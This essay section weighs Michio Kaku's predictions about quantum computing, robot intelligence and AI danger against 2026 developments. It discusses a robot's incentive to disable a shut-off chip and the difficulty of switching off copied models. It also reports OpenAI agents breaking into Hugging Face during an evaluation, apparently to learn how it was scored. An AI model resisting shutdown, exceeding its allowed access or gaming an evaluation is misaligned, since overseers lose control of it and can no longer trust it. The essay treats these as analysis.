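AI has helped with factoring too. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026) covers two numbers from a public list of factoring challenges. RSA-896 is 896 bits long, or 270 decimal digits, while demonstrations of Shor's algorithm on quantum hardware have used numbers such as 15 and 21.

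The new factorisation does not put bank accounts at risk, because RSA keys usually have at least 2,048 bits. A number of that size is tens of billions of times harder to factor than RSA-896, by the standard formula for the number field sieve. Spiropulu and Neven estimate that factoring it would take trillions of years on a supercomputer and hours on a quantum computer, though the quantum computer would have to be far larger than any in use when they wrote.

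They also doubt that AI without quantum help will ever factor large numbers efficiently, because people have searched for a fast method for ordinary computers for about fifty years and failed. That failure is weaker evidence now than when they wrote, because the Exponential Time Hypothesis had also survived for decades before AI refuted it in October 2026. A large quantum computer is still the only known way to break 2,048-bit RSA, but AI has done more to break codes in practice.

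### The machines so far

The main obstacle to larger quantum computers is noise. Slight disturbances spoil a superposition, a problem called decoherence, which Kaku describes correctly. Engineers use error correction, which spreads the information in one reliable "logical" qubit over many physical ones. The computer compares the physical qubits with one another to find errors without measuring the information itself. Extra qubits also add errors, so this helps only if the hardware's error rate is already low enough.

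In December 2024 Google reported that its 105-qubit Willow chip had passed that point. The error rate roughly halved each time the researchers enlarged the grid of qubits that held the data, first from 3 by 3 to 5 by 5 and then to 7 by 7. But in 2025 Craig Gidney of Google estimated that factoring a 2,048-bit number in less than a week would take just under a million noisy qubits. That is more than 9,000 times as many as Willow has.

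Evidence that quantum computers can beat ordinary ones at useful work is also thin. Kaku opens the book with Google's 2019 claim that Sycamore did in 200 seconds what would take a supercomputer 10,000 years. Aaronson objects that researchers soon showed the 10,000-year figure was wrong, although some advantage remains, depending on how you measure it. The task, producing samples from random quantum circuits, tested the machine but wasn't work that anyone needed done.

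A more recent result on Willow is closer to an application. The chip runs a quantum process forwards, disturbs it slightly and runs it backwards to measure how far the disturbance has spread. Spiropulu and Neven call this the first algorithm relevant to AI on which a quantum computer has outperformed supercomputers. The proposed work on proteins is based on this algorithm, which has so far been demonstrated only on small molecules.

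Their essay also gives the strongest version of Kaku's idea that the two technologies will merge. They propose using a quantum computer as a programmable laboratory to produce data for AI to learn from. One example is the hot, dense matter inside a fusion experiment, which lasts for billionths of a second or less. They estimate that collecting one second's worth of measurements would cost hundreds of trillions of dollars. A quantum computer might simulate the same conditions. Their proposal is more plausible than Kaku's suggestion that quantum computers will sift the large amounts of ordinary data that AI uses, because loading all that data into qubits could take more time than the calculation saves.

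The disagreement is sharper over optimisation, or finding the best of many options, such as the cheapest delivery route. Aaronson called the book's promises about optimisation and machine learning "almost entirely wishful thinking". Spiropulu and Neven reply, in effect, with newer algorithms that in theory reach equally good solutions in far fewer steps. For many problems the saving is like that of Grover's algorithm, which slow hardware and error correction can easily cancel out. For a few problems it is exponential, which would matter much more. Their forecasts deserve some caution because Neven founded and leads Google's Quantum AI lab and Spiropulu co-founded a quantum networking company, though their mathematical claims don't depend on those interests.

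Kaku predicts that Silicon Valley may become "the next Rust Belt" when computer power stops doubling every 18 months. He says the thinnest layer of transistors in a chip is about 20 atoms across, and that at about five atoms, electrons will leak out and chips will overheat. His prediction requires quantum computers to replace ordinary ones, not just help with some problems.

Even if Kaku is right about the physics, his argument shows only that silicon chips will stop improving in this way. Quantum computers have no known advantage for most things people do with computers, such as writing documents or playing video, and they need ordinary computers to control them and process their errors. Kaku also told the LSE interviewer that the collapse would not be immediate and that the major Silicon Valley companies were already trying to get into quantum computing. The growth of AI has also greatly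 increased demand for silicon chips.

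## When did Kaku expect machines to become dangerous?

Long before the CNN interview, Kaku forecast that robots would become dangerous around 2100. He gave that date in 2011 while promoting *Physics of the Future*, and again in 2018.

### The forecasts of 2011

*Physics of the Future* divides its forecasts into the near future (up to 2030), midcentury (2030 to 2070) and the far future (2070 to 2100). According to Noguera's *Reading Notes, 9/9*, a reader's summary of the AI chapter, which is subtitled "Rise of the Machines", Kaku thought the AI of 2011 was dumber than a cockroach. He expected plenty of helpful robots by 2030. Between 2030 and 2070, he expected robots to be everywhere, have emotions and consist of interchangeable modules. He expected conscious machines that are generally smarter than people only towards the very end of the century.

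To make his forecasts, Kaku interviewed more than 300 scientists, kept to the known laws of physics, and checked that each technology already had a prototype, according to Carr's review of *Physics of the Future* in Strategic Studies Quarterly. The physicist Neil Gershenfeld (2011), reviewing the book in Physics Today, found the premise appealing because the laws of physics are unlikely to change before 2100.

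Those laws allow a machine as smart as a person, since brains exist, but they don't indicate when someone will build one. The rule about prototypes also makes a forecaster likely to miss new methods. In 2011 nobody had a prototype of ChatGPT or of a conscious robot, so Kaku's date for the conscious robot was closer to a guess than his method suggests.

### The animal ladder

Kaku usually explains the forecast by comparing robots with animals. In April 2011 he said in The Christian Science Monitor's *Is this sci fi* that robots had the intelligence of a cockroach and would eventually be as smart as a cat, dog or monkey. He said that around 2100 people would have to put chips in all the robots "to make sure they don't rebel".

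He gave Biographile a longer version of this animal ladder in 2014, while promoting *The Future of the Mind*. He said robots were at the level of a bug and would be as smart as a mouse, rat, rabbit, dog or cat before they reached the monkey. Real bugs, he added, could hide and find food, which robots could not. In a Reddit question-and-answer session in February 2018, he said robots still had the intelligence of a bug and could "barely walk across a room" (Rivers, 2018, *Robots will need 'chipping' to stop murderous thoughts*). A few weeks later, in Curiosity Daily's *Michio Kaku on Interstellar Travel, Artificial Intelligence, and Immortality*, he put them at the level of "a stupid cockroach". By his account, robots had not moved up the ladder in seven years, and he told the podcast that progress was very slow.

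Kaku considers the monkey stage dangerous because he thinks monkeys are self-aware. He told Curiosity Daily that monkeys know they are not human, whereas a robot does not know it is a robot. In *The Future of Humanity* (2018), he argues that a self-aware robot might set its own goals instead of accepting those its programmers chose. It might then notice that its goals differ from ours, and this conflict of interest would make it a threat. The news site ForkLog published the passage as *Today robots possess the intelligence of a beetle*.

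The same passage outlines Kaku's theory of consciousness, which he says makes self-awareness measurable. He counts the feedback loops that something uses to build a model of itself and its surroundings. A thermostat has one, for temperature, and a flower has perhaps ten, for things like water, sunlight and gravity. Above these are three levels:

- Reptiles and insects model their position in space.
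- Social animals also model their relationships with other members of the group.
- Humans also model time, so they can plan.

Kaku defines self-awareness as the ability to place oneself in a model of the future that fits one's goal. He put the best robots of 2018 at the bottom of the first level.

Kaku's claim that robots become dangerous when they are as intelligent as monkeys does not fit his levels of consciousness very well. He told Nautilus that monkeys belong to the second level and that only humans really understand tomorrow. If so, a robot with a monkey's mind could not plan a future rebellion, and the danger would begin one level higher than he says. It could also begin much sooner, if engineers build a machine that plans well but has little of what the lower levels require. The AI agents of 2026, which work through software jobs of a day or more, are closer to such a machine than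 to any animal.

### The jobs that machines could not do

Nobody can check Kaku's date of 2100 yet, but in the same interviews he named work he considered safe from machines. In Democracy Now!'s *Dr. Michio Kaku on “Physics of the Future”* (April 2011), he listed movies, books, television programmes, software, science, leadership and creativity as things that "cannot be done by machines".

Kaku's prediction was most clearly wrong about software, since AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. It was also wrong about science, at least in mathematics and theoretical computer science, where Claude, with no human input, found the core of the method that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Books and films are harder to judge, because people can disagree about whether a novel written by a program is any good. Kaku gave no time limit in that sentence, but he was describing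 the jobs of the future and advising countries to educate people for them.

His predictions about manual work were much better. Kaku told Democracy Now! that many people were wrong to expect robots to wipe out blue-collar jobs. He said car and textile workers would lose their jobs because their work is repetitive, but gardeners, construction workers and police would keep theirs because every plant, building site and crime is different. On Reddit in 2018, he said that fixing a toilet was also far beyond a robot's abilities.

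The robot results of November 2026 mostly fit that division. *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, from Google DeepMind, describes a proof of concept in which a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. That is a real advance on barely crossing a room, but it is the kind of factory work Kaku expected robots to take, and a failure rate of 1 in 25 could still cause problems on a busy line. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had general-purpose language models control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. That success rate would be too low for a working plumber, and a simulation leaves out much of what makes plumbing hard, such as rusted bolts and hidden pipes.

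Kaku was also roughly right about driverless cars. He told Democracy Now! that Google was aiming to perfect one within eight years, or by 2019. Google's project became Waymo, which opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, although such services still operate only in certain places.

Kaku's explanation of what robots lacked has proved less accurate than his list of manual jobs. He told The Christian Science Monitor that robots don't know that water is wet or that strings pull but do not push, and that programmers would have to write hundreds of millions of such rules. In a November 2017 talk to radiologists, summarised in RSNA's *Imagining the Future* (2017), he gave the example that mothers are older than their daughters. He also said that robots could not recognise a table, argue a legal case or understand morals. By then, programs could already label tables in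 photographs. Language models have since learned most of the obvious facts from text, without anyone writing the rules, and they can draft a legal argument, though they may invent a precedent.

Kaku had come close to seeing how this might happen. He told Biographile in 2014 that the brain is a learning machine, a neural network that rewires itself after each new task, and that scientists had been wrong to think of it as a digital computer. Robots, he said, were "simple adding machines" by comparison. A language model is also a neural network, though a much simplified one that runs on digital computers, and training adjusts its connections. Developers made progress on common sense by building learning machines, not by finishing the list of rules.

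### Can one ladder measure every machine?

A ladder puts abilities in a fixed order. A robot on the dog's rung should be able to do what a mouse does, but not yet what only a monkey or a person can. The order made some sense in 2011, when robots were bad at nearly everything and Kaku could reasonably expect them to improve at everything together.

AI did not develop in that order. Models refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis and proved the Riemann hypothesis before any robot could do a plumber's work. It makes little sense to rank GPT-6.2 Astra above or below a mouse, which can't prove a theorem but can run through an unfamiliar kitchen, squeeze behind the cooker and find food.

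The roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out in the 1980s that some tasks that are hard for people are easy for computers, and the reverse. He suggested that seeing and moving feel effortless to us because evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to perfect them, while abstract reasoning is recent. Training data probably matters as well, since the web contains an enormous amount of mathematics and computer code but very little about what a hand feels when a nut begins to slip.

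Kaku was talking about robots, so he could keep the ladder for machines with bodies and exclude chatbots. "As smart as a mouse" is a vivid way to describe how well a robot gets around. But he also used the ladder to predict when machines would become dangerous, and that prediction depends on abilities arriving in the ladder's order. It implies that people will live with robots as smart as mice, cats and dogs for decades before they have to worry about ones as smart as monkeys. If machines can learn to plan, persuade or break into computers before they have the skills of a dog, people can't rely on the lower rungs for warning.

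It is also unclear how a machine of 2026 would do on Kaku's own test. He told Nautilus that Watson, the IBM program that beat two champions on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, was not self-aware because you could not slap it on the back and congratulate it. It did not know that it was a computer or what a human was. A present-day chatbot can say that it is a program, that the user is a person and what the congratulations are for. These answers don't prove that it is self-aware, since it was trained on a great deal of text about chatbots, but they do mean that the test no longer distinguishes machines that are self-aware from those that are not.

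### The shut-off chip

Kaku proposes that once robots are as intelligent as monkeys, we put a chip in their brains "to shut them off if they have murderous thoughts". He used nearly the same words on Reddit, on Curiosity Daily and in an interview with Hiraga for the Pacific Citizen. The proposal works only if the chip can recognise murderous thoughts and the robot doesn't tamper with the switch.

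The detector has to distinguish an intention to kill from a thought about killing. A robot has to think about murder to help a novelist plot one or help the police solve one. Anthropic's researchers can already find patterns inside a model that correspond to particular concepts, but finding the concept of killing would not by itself show that the model plans to kill someone.

False alarms would be a problem even with a good detector. If a robot considers 10,000 plans a day and the chip wrongly flags one harmless plan in 100,000, the robot would shut down about once every ten days. A million such robots would have 100,000 needless shutdowns a day, some while a robot was driving a car or lifting a patient. Owners would want a less sensitive chip, which would also miss more real threats.

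Curiosity Daily's host, Cody Gough, asked what would happen if people wanted robots to kill. Kaku replied that the robot would shut down because its laws would contradict each other. He was referring to the novelist Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, under which a robot must not harm people, must obey orders and must protect itself. But Asimov's second law makes an exception for orders that conflict with the first, so a robot ordered to kill would refuse. An owner who lies about the purpose of an order is a harder case, because the robot would find no conflict.

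A robot would have a reason to disable its shut-off chip even if it did not hate people, because it cannot achieve any goal while it is off. Kaku recognises this problem but does not expect it soon. He told Curiosity Daily that robots of the 22nd century would be able to remove the chip, and he wrote on Reddit that their escape from "even our most sophisticated fail safe system" was centuries away. He does not explain why a robot clever enough to plot against people would take that long to recognise the chip as an obstacle.

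The chip proposal also depends on the machine having one body with one brain. A language model is a set of numbers that people can copy to another computer, and turning off one copy does not stop the others. A shut-off for such a system has to work through the computers it runs on and the accounts it can use. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, made a more practical proposal in October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks*, he wants companies to treat an advanced model like any powerful insider who might make mistakes or be compromised, and an authorised person should always be able to stop it in the middle of a task. This leaves the judgement to a person, so it does not need a detector of murderous thoughts, but someone still has to notice the problem in time and the switch has to work.

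Once the chip fails, Kaku advises people to "merge with" the robots. He told Curiosity Daily that merged people would still look much like us but would have superhuman powers, for example by downloading their consciousness into a mechanical body. On Reddit he said that people in the far future would have to decide how far to merge. Merging, if it is possible, might reduce the conflict of interest between people and machines. But Kaku would begin it after the robots had escaped control, when they might have no reason to agree.

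### Harm without understanding

The tape recorder comparison supports the idea in the headlines that people were worrying too much only if we assume that a program that understands nothing has no aims of its own, and that a program with no aims of its own is not dangerous.

Kaku had given a counterexample to the second assumption in 2018, when he told Creighton, in *Powerful predictions for the future from a leading physicist*, that "the only immediate danger is automatic killing machines". He described a drone that recognises the human form and has permission to shoot at it. After a mistake or a short circuit, it "just keeps shooting". Such a drone could kill people without understanding anything or having any plans. The shut-off chip would not help either, because it is meant to detect murderous thoughts, not faulty circuits. A drone built to kill would also set the chip off while working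 as intended.

A program also doesn't need aims of its own to be dangerous when a person with bad aims is using it. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. Stealing files harms the victim whether or not the program understands them. The centre's findings also partly support people who think the alarm is excessive. It said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

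The first assumption is weaker than it was in 2023. A chatbot that answers one message at a time has little opportunity to pursue a goal, but an agent pursues one over many steps, whether or not it understands the goal in a human sense. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR found in August that they seemed to have done so mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

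The tape-recorder argument has some force against the fear that a chatbot secretly resents people and is waiting to revolt, because a machine that only replays text would not resent anyone. But that fear was a small part of what experts had warned about, and most of what chatbots produce is not replayed text.

### Has Kaku changed his mind?

Kaku placed the danger from machines in the distant future more consistently than the headlines suggest. In July 2017 he appeared on CNN International to discuss a dispute between Elon Musk, who regarded AI as a threat to humanity, and Mark Zuckerberg, who expected it to bring prosperity. In *The Future of Humanity* he wrote that Zuckerberg was right about the coming decades, when AI would create jobs and wealth, and that Musk was right about the long run, once robots became self-aware. He told Hiraga that the crisis was perhaps a century away.

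Someone with that view could call the media's excitement about chatbots hyperventilation in 2023 and still believe that machines will one day be a mortal threat. The notice of Kaku's Fox News appearance on his official website, *KAKU ON AI “DOUBLE-EDGED SWORD”* (2025), says that the ethical dilemmas of AI must be addressed. The wording is the website's, but Kaku had used the title's phrase before, telling Biographile in 2014 that "all science is a double-edged sword". The notice shifts the emphasis from a threat a century away to one that needs attention now, but it doesn't reverse his view or give a new date.

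He has been less consistent about machine understanding. In a 2014 interview with Nautilus, he predicted that a robot would one day talk about the sensation of redness better than any human poet, and said that whether it really understood redness would then be irrelevant. In a 2018 interview, Gough objected that a program built from a dead person's records would only be a copy. Kaku answered that it was a tape recorder if you define a person as a biological entity, but an immortal version of the person if you define them by their memories and experiences. In both interviews he was willing to judge a machine by what it can do, whereas on CNN he judged chatbots by how he thought they were made.

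Kaku does not seem to have withdrawn the 2023 remark. His official website lists AI appearances up to the Diary of a CEO interview of May 2026, and none of the notices mentions a retraction. But the notices are short advertisements for interviews, so he may have qualified the remark on air.
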